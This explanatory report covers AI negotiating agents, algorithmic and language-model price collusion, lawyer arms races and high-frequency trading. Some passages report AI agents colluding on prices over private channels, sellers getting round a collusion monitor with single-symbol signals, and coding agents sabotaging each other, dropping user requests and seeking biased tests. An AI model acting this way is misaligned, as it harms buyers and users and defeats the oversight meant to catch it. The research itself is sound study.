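A principal can tell an agent to bargain more patiently than the principal would. When sellers' real discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more when told it was 0.9. This resembles a mild form of Schelling's commitment, because the agent holds out longer than its principal would want to.

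Exaggerating patience worked partly because the researchers told both agents the false number as a fact. A real buyer would have no reason to believe it. It also wasn't always the best choice. When buyers' real discount factor was 0.9, five of the nine models did better if their instructions made them less patient.

The researchers changed only one side's instructions at a time, so we don't know what would happen if both principals exaggerated. Hadfield and Koh's warning about two stubborn agents applies to that case. If each agent waits for the other to give in, both principals could be harmed by a delay that neither wanted.

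### When refusals help

A refused offer isn't always a loss. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had groups of three trade colored chips. For most colors, players knew what a chip was worth to themselves but not to the others. They made nine proposals per game and kept any increase in the value of their chips.

After 216 people had played, the researchers replayed the same games with two language models from 2024 and with *Bayesian agents*. These are programs that estimate what the other players value from the offers they accept or refuse, then propose the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves. Here are the results with three colors:

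| Players | Share of the possible gains | Proposer's average gain from an accepted offer |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 |
| People | 59% | $1.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 |

The Bayesian agents earned the most, even though they asked for more chips than they gave and the others often refused. They learned from each refusal by ruling out any values the other agent might place on the chips that would have made the offer worth accepting. They also accepted every offer that improved their own position instead of holding out for a better one, so their aggressive proposals didn't lead to a standoff.

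GPT-4o made generous offers that other copies of the model usually accepted, but these quick, early trades sometimes used up chips that the players needed later. In one example from the study, a player gained $1.80 by trading nine red chips for nine blue ones, but then didn't have enough red chips to accept the next offer, which would have been worth $2.00. Players can therefore miss gains even when they agree on most trades.

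Every group contained only one type of player, so the Bayesian agents never played against a language model. Qian and colleagues warn that more demanding opponents could exploit the language models' generosity. The Bayesian agents' greedy offers might also work less well in a market where people remember who made them a bad offer.

### No deal or a late deal?

Deadlock between capable agents mostly leads to delay when they can easily try another round, and to no deal when the rules stop them from trying again. The sealed-offer game allows only one try, as did the auctions in *Who Should Know What?*, where agents that knew everyone's limits still lost many trades. With ten rounds, the same kind of disagreement usually ends in a deal. The MIT competition offers weak evidence that tough instructions may still prevent some deals outright, but in the supply-chain study, negotiations failed only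 because time ran out.

Delay can make a fair price unfair. Suppose the two agents settle on $80 for the bicycle after ten days, and each day of waiting reduces the seller's gain by 1% and the buyer's by 4%. Their $20 gains are then worth about $18.10 to the seller and $13.30 to the buyer, so the seller gets 58% of what is left.

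## Can opposing agents collude, and at whose expense?

Sellers' agents can collude against buyers, even when they can't exchange messages. In a 2026 experiment where GPT-5.2 set prices for two competing firms, the average price was about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the price a monopolist would charge. There is much less evidence that the buyer's agent and the seller's agent in one deal collude with each other, whether against the parties they represent or against someone outside the deal.

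People use "collusion" for several kinds of agreement between agents, and different people pay for each kind. If two bicycle shops' agents both refuse to go below $95, buyers pay. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent add a $6 inspection that neither principal wants, because the company that supplies both agents also sells inspections, the buyer and the seller pay. If the agents agree on $80 but record $40 for the bicycle and $40 for an old lock, a marketplace that takes 10% of the bicycle's price loses $4. In this last example, both agents serve their principals well and the deal has a perfect balance score, which covers only the two principals.

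### Why a shop might not undercut its rival

Suppose two shops buy the same model of bicycle for $60 each and both charge $90. Ten buyers a week choose the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are the same, so each shop makes a weekly profit of $150. A shop that cuts its price to $89 gets all ten buyers and makes $290. If the shops competed for only one week, they would undercut each other until there was almost no profit left.

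When they compete every week, the other shop can respond with a price war and then let prices recover:

| Week | Prices | Profit of the shop that undercut | Profit if it hadn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $89 and $90 | $290 | $150 |
| 2 | Both $65 | $25 | $150 |
| 3 | Both $75 | $75 | $150 |
| 4 | Both $85 | $125 | $150 |
| Total | | $515 | $600 |

Both shops are back at $90 in week 5, and the shop that undercut has lost $85. Undercutting pays only if a shop values next week's money at less than about 73% of this week's. Two patient shops can therefore keep the price at $90 without discussing it, which is called *tacit collusion*.

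Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple learning programs can discover this for themselves. The programs used *Q-learning*. Such a program keeps an estimate of how much long-run profit each price will bring in each situation. It usually picks the price with the best estimate, but sometimes tries another at random. Here is roughly how two of them can learn to keep prices high:

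1. Each program tries many prices and finds that undercutting wins customers.
2. Each learns to answer a low price with a low price, because it sells little if it stays expensive.
3. Poor profits now follow every price cut, so the programs lower their estimates of what undercutting is worth.
4. When both prices are low, the programs find that they earn more if they raise them together, so prices climb back.

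The programs consistently set prices above the competitive level. They punished price cuts for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices. This also happened when the sellers had different costs or when there were more sellers. *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues) showed that when the programs can't fully observe each other, an unlucky drop in demand can also start a price war.

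### Two petrol stations with the same kind of software

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations used it, so they looked for stations whose pricing patterns changed abruptly. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread. Because a station might adopt the software when its local market was already changing, the researchers used decisions made at the brands' headquarters to estimate the software's own effect.

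The software raised margins only at stations that had local competitors. In an earlier working paper, Assad and the same co-authors put that increase at 9%. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. A margin is what the station keeps after paying for the fuel, so a 28% rise would take a station from 8 cents a litre to just over 10.

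If the software had simply been better at predicting demand, it should have helped stations without competitors too. The results therefore suggest that it weakened competition. They don't show how, though, because the researchers could see the stations' prices but not the programs that set them.

### Language models need no training

Many economists doubted that firms would ever use programs that learn to collude, because Q-learning programs need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models avoid these problems.

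In one experiment, two copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent could see both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The researchers told each agent to maximize long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or say that its competitor was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

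Each unit cost $1. The competitive price was $1.47, the point at which neither firm could earn more that round by changing only its own price. A monopolist owning both firms would have charged $1.92. The researchers ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. When they reminded the agents that a lower price usually sells more, the average price was still $1.69. When they instead repeated the goal of long-run profit, prices were higher and profits came close to a monopolist's.

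Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents held back from price cuts to avoid a price war. They rewound the runs to an early round and replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then chose much higher prices. In ordinary pricing, the agents tended to answer a price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several rounds, which also fits the pattern of punishment and recovery.

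In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4, at a high reasoning setting. It still kept prices high, at an average of $1.79. The firms' average profit was about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

A merchant might not realize this is happening. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered that it wouldn't.

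### What changes when the agents can talk?

Agents that can message each other may collude explicitly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games with three to eight agents, each with the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximizing its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one said that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

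When Anthropic removed the channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public list of offers. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but doesn't report how high the prices were. Sellers who compete fiercely can also end up with identical prices, so the matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, much weaker than the agreed price floors.

Others besides Anthropic have found this. According to the forum report *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, models from every major developer repeatedly used an optional chat channel to form cartels without being told to.

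### Is it really collusion?

Prices can stay high even when sellers don't fear punishment. Suppose a learning program tries $70 for the bicycle once, in a week when its rival happens to charge $65. It sells nothing, gives $70 a poor rating, and never tries it again. It may then keep charging $90 because it never learned that undercutting its rival can win sales. Economists call this insufficient exploration, and Hadfield and Koh cite two studies that suggest it as a cause of high prices.

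Another objection is that the result depends on how the program learns. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes work by Asker and colleagues, who found that prices can become competitive if programs also learn from the profits they would have earned at other prices. Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the programs in that work explored mechanically, and that programs that explore at random do learn genuine collusion.

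The buyer pays $90 either way, but the remedy may differ. A better learning method could fix a program that hasn't explored enough, but not one that has correctly learned that a price war would cost it money.

Language models may keep prices high for both reasons. The test with rewritten notes shows that fear of a price war matters, at least for GPT-4. But Lee found something closer to habit in four cheap models. They set prices for four competing sellers over 200 rounds, with as little reasoning as possible. After the first 30 rounds, the Claude and Gemini agents rarely changed their prices. When a competitor newly undercut them, they cut their own prices only about one time in five. In the two-shop example, a shop that expected so little retaliation would do better to undercut.

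The next table shows Lee's results. The competitive price was 1.33 and a monopolist would have charged 2.05. The last column gives the sellers' extra profit as a percentage of the extra profit a monopolist would have made:

| Models running the four sellers | Average price | Extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% |
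| Four copies of DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four copies of GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

Agents can hurt buyers without helping the sellers they work for. GPT-5 nano's sellers charged the highest prices in the table but made less than they would have in a competitive market, because prices had drifted so high that many customers bought nothing. Four of the 20 Gemini markets also got stuck at a price of 3.00, where each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative arrangement.

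### Does collusion require identical agents?

Early experiments mostly used identical programs, but real competitors may buy their agents from different companies. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested which differences matter, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Competing sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents with the same data | 22% |
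| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data than the other | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A short-sighted seller has more reason to undercut, and a seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably punish a cut. Unequal model size made almost no difference, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

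Equal information can protect a buyer from a better-informed seller, but equal information among sellers makes it easier for them to collude against that buyer. Equal patience has the same two effects. Giving everyone equally good agents and data could therefore make each negotiation more balanced and still raise prices across the market.

Using agents from different companies doesn't reliably prevent collusion. Lee found no significant difference on average between mixed markets and markets with only one model. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers were more collusive than markets with either model alone, while markets with all four models were nearly competitive. Gemini always opened at the highest price, so the others may have used its price as a reference point. Of the three models that profitably kept prices high, Gemini earned the least because the others priced a few cents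 below it.

Some sellers will also keep setting prices by hand. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) gives distrust of the software and pressure from regulators as reasons. The German result suggests that even one such seller can keep margins down, since margins in two-station markets didn't rise until both stations had the software.

### Can buyers' agents break it up?

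Most of these experiments simulate the buyers with a formula that reduces purchases as prices rise, so the buyers can't haggle or organize. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) uses language models on both sides. Over 30 rounds, five sellers who valued each lot of metal at $80 traded with five buyers who valued it at $100. In each round, every agent could name a price, and the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. The researchers took $90 as the competitive price and ran ten sessions in which the sellers could message each other and ten in which they couldn't.

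They also tried adding an overseer that watched the messages for signs of collusion, and a note from the sellers' CEO threatening to shut them down if their margins were too low. The third column converts each average price into the same split of the gains for the bicycle:

| Sellers' situation | Average price | Bicycle price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $75.42 | $613 |
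| Messages | $90.52 | $81.04 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $72.48 | $365 |
| Messages and a threat from the CEO | $96.26 | $92.52 | $378 |
| Messages, an overseer and a threat | $96.16 | $92.32 | $450 |

Sellers tried to coordinate more when they could talk, but this raised the average price only to about the competitive level. The threat raised the price much more. But because it gave each seller its own reason to refuse low prices, we can't tell how much of the increase came from collusion.

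Sellers also made fewer trades when they held out for more. Out of a possible 150 trades, they made about 80 when they couldn't talk, 43 when they could, and 23 when they could talk and were under threat. These are rough estimates, calculated by dividing total profit by the average profit per trade, and the profit figures vary a lot between sessions. Still, sellers seem to have lost trades because the buyers' agents refused to pay high prices. That refusal protected buyers from some bad prices, but both sides also missed many deals that would have benefited them.

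The overseer reduced coordination but didn't stop the attempts. After it caught the sellers, they could send no more than five characters, and some used a single symbol to suggest holding or lowering the price. When the CEO had threatened the sellers, the overseer made almost no difference to prices.

Besides refusing, buyers' agents could pool orders. In the two-shop example, suppose an agent combines forty buyers' purchases into a single, one-off order. A shop that wins it at $89 makes $1,160, compared with $600 for supplying half of it at $90. The extra $560 exceeds the $225 the shop would lose in the price war that follows, so it should undercut. Both shops have the same incentive, which should push the price well below $89. Regular pooled orders would work less well, because the other shop could retaliate on the next large order.

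Switching quickly to the cheapest seller might not help buyers break up collusion. *Agentic AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical market in which two airlines and a large group of travelers all use agents. Collusion survives if the travelers' agents rush to whichever airline cuts its fare, but may break down if they move only some of the bookings at first. One possible reason is that a sudden loss of bookings alerts the other airline, which then matches the fare before the first has gained much. This is only a thought experiment, and it seems less convincing when airlines can see each other's fares directly, because slower switching would then only make a fare cut less profitable.

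Buyers' agents can also collude against sellers. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both. If they competed fully, they would bid its whole value. When their instructions emphasized that lower bids mean higher profits, each gained an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction. At that rate, the seller of a bicycle worth $100 to both bidders would get about $77, compared with almost $99 when the instructions emphasized that higher bids win more often.

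Supermarkets' agents could hold down the price of carrots in the same way. An agent would help each farmer haggle, but it wouldn't make the supermarkets compete for the carrots.

### Could both agents turn against their principals?

When two agents negotiate only the price, they can't both fail their principals, because every dollar one side loses goes to the other. They can still hurt both sides by adding a fee or abandoning a good deal. If they add an unwanted $6 inspection, for example, the buyer might pay $83 and the seller receive $77, so each loses $3 compared with a sale at $80.

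There seems to be no direct test of whether opposing bargaining agents collude. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes failures such as an agent revealing its principal's lowest price. That is disloyal, but it isn't collusion unless the other agent also gives something up. The agents in Project Swap that took worse books so that everyone could have one came closer to collusion, but the event's purpose made that reasonable.

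The nearest evidence comes from another of Anthropic's experiments. Three copies of a model had instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. They didn't know about each other at first, and soon began sabotaging each other's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. In several of these runs, the agents held a contest to see which version performed best, and the losers gave up on what their users had asked for.

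These agents put an agreement with each other above their instructions, which an agent haggling over a price could also do. But the users might well have preferred a truce to sabotage, and in many of the truces the agents asked a human to step in. The agents also kept competing. In one contest, the agent that wanted the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favor Rust. The experiment gave the agents no way to gain at their users' expense, so it is weak evidence about agents whose provider profits from an unwanted fee.

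There is little sign in markets that copies of one model treat each other especially well. The seller still got about two thirds of the gains when two copies of o3 negotiated. Lee also describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which competing firms run by the same model colluded no more than firms run by models from different companies.

### When someone outside the deal pays

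When a marketplace sells a seller the top position in its search results, the shopper may be worse off. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates this with a marketplace, six sellers and a shopping agent. The marketplace could rank products by quality or by how much the sellers paid. The sellers could pay for prominence and write descriptions designed to influence the agent. The marketplace and the sellers used Q-learning and never communicated.

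| Who learned to exploit the shopping agent | Change in shoppers' gains |
|---|---|
| Only the sellers | +9.6% |
| Only the marketplace | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

If the two effects had simply added up, shoppers would have lost 17.4%. When the marketplace ranked products by quality, the better sellers could afford more persuasive descriptions, so persuasion led shoppers to better products. When it ranked them by payment, sellers of weak products could buy the positions that the agent favored, and persuasive descriptions helped sell those products. In a separate test, the sellers' efforts hurt shoppers only when the marketplace ignored quality completely.

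Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion" because the marketplace and the sellers aren't competitors. Neither is tempted to undercut the other, so the arrangement doesn't need punishment to last.

However, the shopping agent was a formula, not a language model, and much of the harm came from its assumed preference for products near the top of the list. Some tests of real shopping agents have found a strong preference like this, but in the simulated restaurant market described earlier, three leading models chose about equally from every position. The shopping simulation shows how a biased agent could harm shoppers, not how much they lose today. There is even less evidence on what happens when a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiate terms that a third party has to pay for, such as the hidden half of the bicycle's price.

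### One company behind many agents

Sellers who use the same model may act alike without trying to coordinate. In Lee's experiment, Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude sellers at exactly 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Outside markets, Anthropic found that when 30 copies of a model started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their part of the project the same name. Competing shops that all ask the same model for an opening price could therefore get the same high number on the first day.

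*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) gives a mathematical analysis of two sellers that rely on the same model and so share any internal bias it has. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) compares a shared software supplier to the hub of a wheel and the firms that use its software to the spokes. The firms might coordinate through the supplier without contacting each other.

The supplier could also do this on purpose. Hadfield and Koh call it "backdoor collusion" when a company sells agents because they keep prices high. Each shop would just be buying the most profitable agent available.

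Shared agents can cause problems on the buyers' side too. If a million shoppers use agents with unrelated quirks, their mistakes mostly cancel out. But Hadfield and Koh warn that if the agents all favour the same marketplace, their mistakes can distort prices for everyone.

A company that supplies agents to both sides has to choose whose interests to protect. In the two-shop example, keeping the price at $90 instead of $65 earns each shop an extra $125 a week and costs each buyer $25, so the ten buyers lose exactly what the two shops gain. But the shops would pay every week for an agent that keeps the price high, while each buyer would pay at most $25, once a decade, to avoid it.

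## Does matching the other side's agent lead to parity or to wasted spending?

Matching the other side's agent often leads to both parity and wasted spending. When the agents are equally good, the split returns to roughly where it started, but both sides have paid for an agent. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) found this pattern in pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police and fire unions. The towns won 41% of cases when neither side had a lawyer and 45% when both did. Two agents are worth their cost only if they provide some benefit besides offsetting each other, such as saving time or finding deals that people would miss.

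### Two fees and the same price

Suppose the bicycle's seller and buyer would settle on $80 if they haggled in person. Each can pay $3 for an agent. Against someone without an agent, it moves the price by $8 in its principal's favor, but two agents cancel out. Here is what each side gains after paying any fee:

| | Buyer has no agent | Buyer has an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Seller has no agent | Seller $20, buyer $20 | Seller $12, buyer $25 |
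| Seller has an agent | Seller $25, buyer $12 | Seller $17, buyer $17 |

The seller gains $5 by getting an agent whether or not the buyer gets one, and the same is true for the buyer. So both pay for agents, the price goes back to $80, and each ends up $3 worse off than if neither had an agent. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side's own best choice leaves both worse off.

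Matching the other side's agent restores the original split between the two principals, which may not be even. If a hurried buyer would have paid $90 in person, two equal agents bring the price back to $90.

Agents can also be useful for reasons other than moving the price. If each one saves its principal an hour of haggling worth $5, each side gains $22 when both have agents, and neither wants to go back to bargaining without them. In general, let a be how far an agent moves the price against someone without one, v the value it creates for its principal whatever the other side does, and x its fee. An agent is worth getting if x < a + v, but two agents leave both sides better off than none only if x < v. The prisoner's dilemma arises when the fee is between v and a + v. If agents are free, neither side wastes money by having one.

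Buyers and sellers find it harder to agree to give up their agents when one side's agent is better. Suppose the seller's agent raises the price by $12 and the buyer's lowers it by $8, so the price with both agents is $84. After the fee, the seller gains $21, which is $1 more than before anyone had an agent, while the buyer gains only $13. A retailer with a better agent than its customers may therefore want both sides to keep using agents.

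### How much would each side spend on a better agent?

Even if basic agents are free, each side may pay for a better one. Ashenfelter and colleagues point out that someone who can buy a larger advantage with more money will keep spending until the last dollar gains them only a dollar. How much of the gains this uses up depends on how strongly spending affects the split. A standard formula from the economics of contests is:

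seller's share = s^r / (s^r + b^r)

Here s and b are what the seller and buyer spend on the deal, and r is how much outspending the other side matters. When each side chooses its best response to the other, both spend the same amount, which is $10 × r for the bicycle:

| r | Share from spending twice as much as the other side | What each side spends | What each side has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | $1 | $19 |
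| 0.5 | 59% | $5 | $15 |
| 1 | 67% | $10 | $10 |
| 2 | 80% | $20 | $0 |

The price is $80 in every row, so the balance score is always a perfect 1. In the last row, the two sides split the gains equally but spend all of them on agents.

We don't know what r is for AI bargainers. In the office market, a better model was worth about $2.50 an item, but we can't tell from that how quickly further spending stops being worthwhile.

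### What lawyers did in New Jersey

From 1978 to 1995, when New Jersey towns and their police and fire unions couldn't agree on pay, the default was final-offer arbitration. Each side proposed a raise, and an arbitrator had to choose one of the two proposals without compromise. Ashenfelter and colleagues collected 814 of these cases. This is how often the employer won:

| | Union had no lawyer | Union had a lawyer |
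|---|---|---|
| Employer had no lawyer | 41% | 19% |
| Employer had a lawyer | 71% | 45% |

A lawyer helped when only one side had one, but the advantage largely disappeared when both sides did. The difference between 41% and 45% is small enough that it could be chance. After allowing for how much each side had asked for, hiring a lawyer raised a side's chance of winning by an estimated 25 percentage points or so.

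Hiring a lawyer was easily worth the money. Lawyers cost unions about $5,000 per case and employers up to $15,000, but a lawyer moved the raise that arbitrators thought reasonable by more than two percentage points. A permanent 1% raise was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 per officer, so the fee was worthwhile even with a force of five to ten officers.

Employers and unions took years to start using lawyers routinely. In 1978, both sides had lawyers in only 30% of cases. By the end of the period, each side used one about 90% of the time. Employers were slower to start, perhaps because they hadn't learned how much going without a lawyer hurt their chances, or perhaps because they hoped unions would also hold back. An employer without a lawyer won only 19% of the time against a union that had one.

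The researchers didn't assign lawyers at random, so lawyers may have looked effective partly because they turned down weak cases. But experiments that offered people lawyers at random have also tended to find that lawyers help. Seron and colleagues (2001), in an experiment cited by Ashenfelter and colleagues, found that tenants who were offered a lawyer had fewer bad outcomes than tenants who weren't. Landlords often have a lawyer already, so a tenant who gets one is no longer in the worst position, which is facing a lawyer without having one. A matching agent can be well worth having for that tenant, even if both sides would have saved money had neither hired one.

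Civil claims that went to arbitration in Pittsburgh show how much the fees can matter. Ashenfelter and colleagues combined the average awards with a common arrangement in which the plaintiff's lawyer keeps a third:

| Who had a lawyer | Share of the claim awarded | What the plaintiff kept |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 60% | 60% |
| Plaintiff only | 82% | 55% |
| Defendant only | 24% | 24% |
| Both sides | 65% | 43% |

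At that fee, a plaintiff gained nothing by being the only one with a lawyer. But when the defendant had a lawyer, a plaintiff kept 43% with a lawyer and only 24% without one. Plaintiffs could therefore hire lawyers just to avoid that loss. Defendants didn't benefit when both sides had lawyers either, since they paid slightly more of the claim, plus their own lawyer's fee.

Lawyers did create some value in New Jersey between 1978 and 1983. Employers with lawyers offered raises more than half a percentage point higher, which brought the two sides' proposals closer together. The researchers suggest that the lawyers were correcting their clients' unrealistic expectations. They found no such effect after 1983, when lawyers seem mainly to have helped their clients win.

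### Can representatives agree to cooperate?

*Disputing Through Agents* (Gilson and Mnookin, 1994) argues that lawyers can help settle conflicts between clients who don't trust each other. Each client can choose a lawyer with a reputation for cooperating. That lawyer has a reason to resist using unfair tactics for one client, because losing the reputation would drive away future clients. The more common view at the time, according to *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, was that lawyers prolong disputes and enrich themselves at their clients' expense.

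For this to work, each client has to reveal their choice of lawyer before the fight starts and be unable to switch quietly to a more aggressive one. It also helps if lawyers can recognize cooperation. But lawyers who know each other well don't always cooperate, and some are more hostile in court towards a former colleague to show they aren't going easy on them.

An AI company could build a similar reputation faster than any lawyer, because its agent might handle more negotiations in a day than a lawyer does in a career. But a principal can change the agent's instructions in seconds, and the other side can't see them. A company could fix this by locking some of the instructions and letting anyone check which agent they are dealing with.

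AI agents could also reduce the temptation to get an agent first. Ashenfelter and colleagues note that hiring a lawyer first is worthwhile only because the other side takes time to hire its own. Anyone can start an AI agent in a minute, so both sides might hold back, each knowing the other could respond at once. But each would have to be able to tell whether the other was using an agent, which isn't easy in a text chat.

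### The race for a stale price

Stock markets have the longest record of algorithms on both sides of a trade. High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second. Many are *market makers*, which offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The difference, called the *spread*, is what other investors pay to trade immediately.

A market maker's price can go out of date before it has time to change it. In this simplified example, ten equally fast firms compete over one old price:

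1. A market maker offers to sell shares in a fund that tracks the US stock market for $100.02 each.
2. The price of a contract tied to the same stocks jumps in Chicago, and all ten firms can see that the fund is now worth $100.10.
3. The market maker tries to cancel its offer, while the other nine firms try to buy at the old price.
4. The exchange handles the messages one at a time. Nine times out of ten, one of the nine buyers gets there before the cancellation and makes 8 cents a share at the market maker's expense.

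Market makers widen the spread to cover these losses, so other investors pay more. All ten firms have the same information and equally good technology, but only one of them wins the money. Each firm can improve its chances by getting slightly faster, and so can its rivals.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied opportunities to profit from brief price gaps between a fund and a futures contract that both track the S&P 500. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Competition made firms spend more to reach these opportunities first, but the typical profit on each one hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points per unit traded.

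*The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) gives an example of that spending. A $300 million private cable project from 2010 cut the round trip for a message between New York and Chicago from about 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster.

### Who wins the races?

Budish and colleagues estimated that this one kind of trade was worth about $75 million a year. It was hard to measure all such races, because ordinary market data record the order that won but not the ones that arrived too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message records for 43 trading days in autumn 2015, including the failed attempts. They found:

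| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in an average FTSE 100 stock | 537, or about one a minute |
| Winner's most common lead over the first loser | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume that took place in races | 22% |
| Average prize | About £2 |
| Races won by the top three firms | About 55% |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |

The leads were so small that in about 4% of races, random delays inside the exchange's system reversed the order of arrival and the later message won. Even so, the same few firms kept winning. The top six made about 80% of the trades that exploited outdated prices, by volume, but had posted only 42% of those prices. Slower participants had posted most of the rest, so even in a market full of algorithms, most competitors could not match the fastest firms.

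The races cost investors about half a basis point of the value they trade, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues write that ordinary households don't need to worry about this. The cost adds up for large investors, though, and they estimate that ending the races would make it 17% cheaper to trade immediately. They also estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. That figure is a rough extrapolation from nine weeks of trading in one country, and their alternative calculations range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

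Much of the $5 billion may simply move from some investors to the fastest firms, so not all of it is waste. The waste is what those firms spend on cables, specialized chips and talented engineers to win. In theory, equally matched firms should spend nearly the whole prize. But only a few firms win most of the races, so they probably keep some of it as profit.

### Didn't algorithms make trading cheaper?

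Algorithms have also saved investors money. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld tested this in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, using a 2003 change at the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange began updating the best available prices automatically instead of by hand, which gave trading algorithms faster feedback. It made the change for some stocks before others, and because it chose the timing, the researchers could separate the effect of algorithms from other reasons for cheaper trading. For large companies' shares, spreads narrowed, and market makers lost less to better-informed traders.

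This is consistent with the evidence on races. Aquilina and colleagues write that electronic trading has brought clear improvements overall, though most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Investors saved a lot when computers replaced slow, expensive people. Making a fast computer a few microseconds faster probably helped them much less, though it could still win a race.

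New Jersey's lawyers at first helped moderate employers' offers, but later they mostly countered each other. AI bargaining agents may follow the same pattern. Someone who has never had help with a negotiation could gain a lot from their first agent, but ten years later they may be paying for upgrades only because everyone else is.

### Would it help to slow the market down?

Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with *frequent batch auctions*. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, treat them as simultaneous, and trade them all at a single price. A lead of 10 microseconds would then matter only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, which is one ten-thousandth of the time. Otherwise, the market maker could cancel in time. If it didn't, the firms chasing its $100.02 offer would have to compete on price instead of speed,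 which would push the price towards $100.10.

The disadvantage is that nobody can trade between auctions, so prices respond to news later. If the auctions are too far apart, prices go stale, and if they are too close together, some of the race returns.

The best real-world test comes from Taiwan, whose stock exchange ran auctions every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading in March 2020. The results are disputed:

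- *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* reports that Lee and colleagues (2026) found that trading became easier and prices more accurate for small and medium-sized companies. Prices for large companies became only slightly more accurate. But fast traders got more of the benefit than slow ones, and private individuals' losses on smaller companies' shares grew.
- Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) argues that continuous trading narrows spreads and helps prices reflect new information. The company is a major high-speed trading firm, so it has a stake in the answer.
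- Other researchers found the opposite after Taiwan's switch, with higher trading costs and fewer shares on offer at the posted prices, as the theory of races predicts.

The timing may partly explain the disagreement. Taiwan switched during the stock market crash at the start of the Covid pandemic, when trading costs were changing everywhere. Its auctions were also fifty times further apart than the ones Budish and colleagues suggested, so even a clear result wouldn't show what faster auctions would do.

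Europe's experience is even weaker evidence about the proposal. Some European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, but *Evolution of Market Microstructure* cites a 2019 regulatory review in which 99.9% of the orders in these auctions were priced from another market. The auctions can protect someone from a race, but they depend on continuous trading elsewhere to find the price.

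A *speed bump* is a simpler remedy. The American exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which gives it time to update orders whose price automatically follows the wider market before a faster trader can trade against them at an outdated price. The delay doesn't protect an ordinary offer, because the market maker's cancellation has to wait too. Several exchanges have therefore proposed delaying only the traders who want to take an offer. Aquilina and colleagues write that regulators have had to rule on particular speed bumps but haven't reached a broad consensus.

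A speed bump on one exchange may also move the problem to another. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) describes a model by Brolley and Cimon in which better-informed traders concentrate on the exchange without a delay. Market makers there would then face more of these traders, who cost them money.

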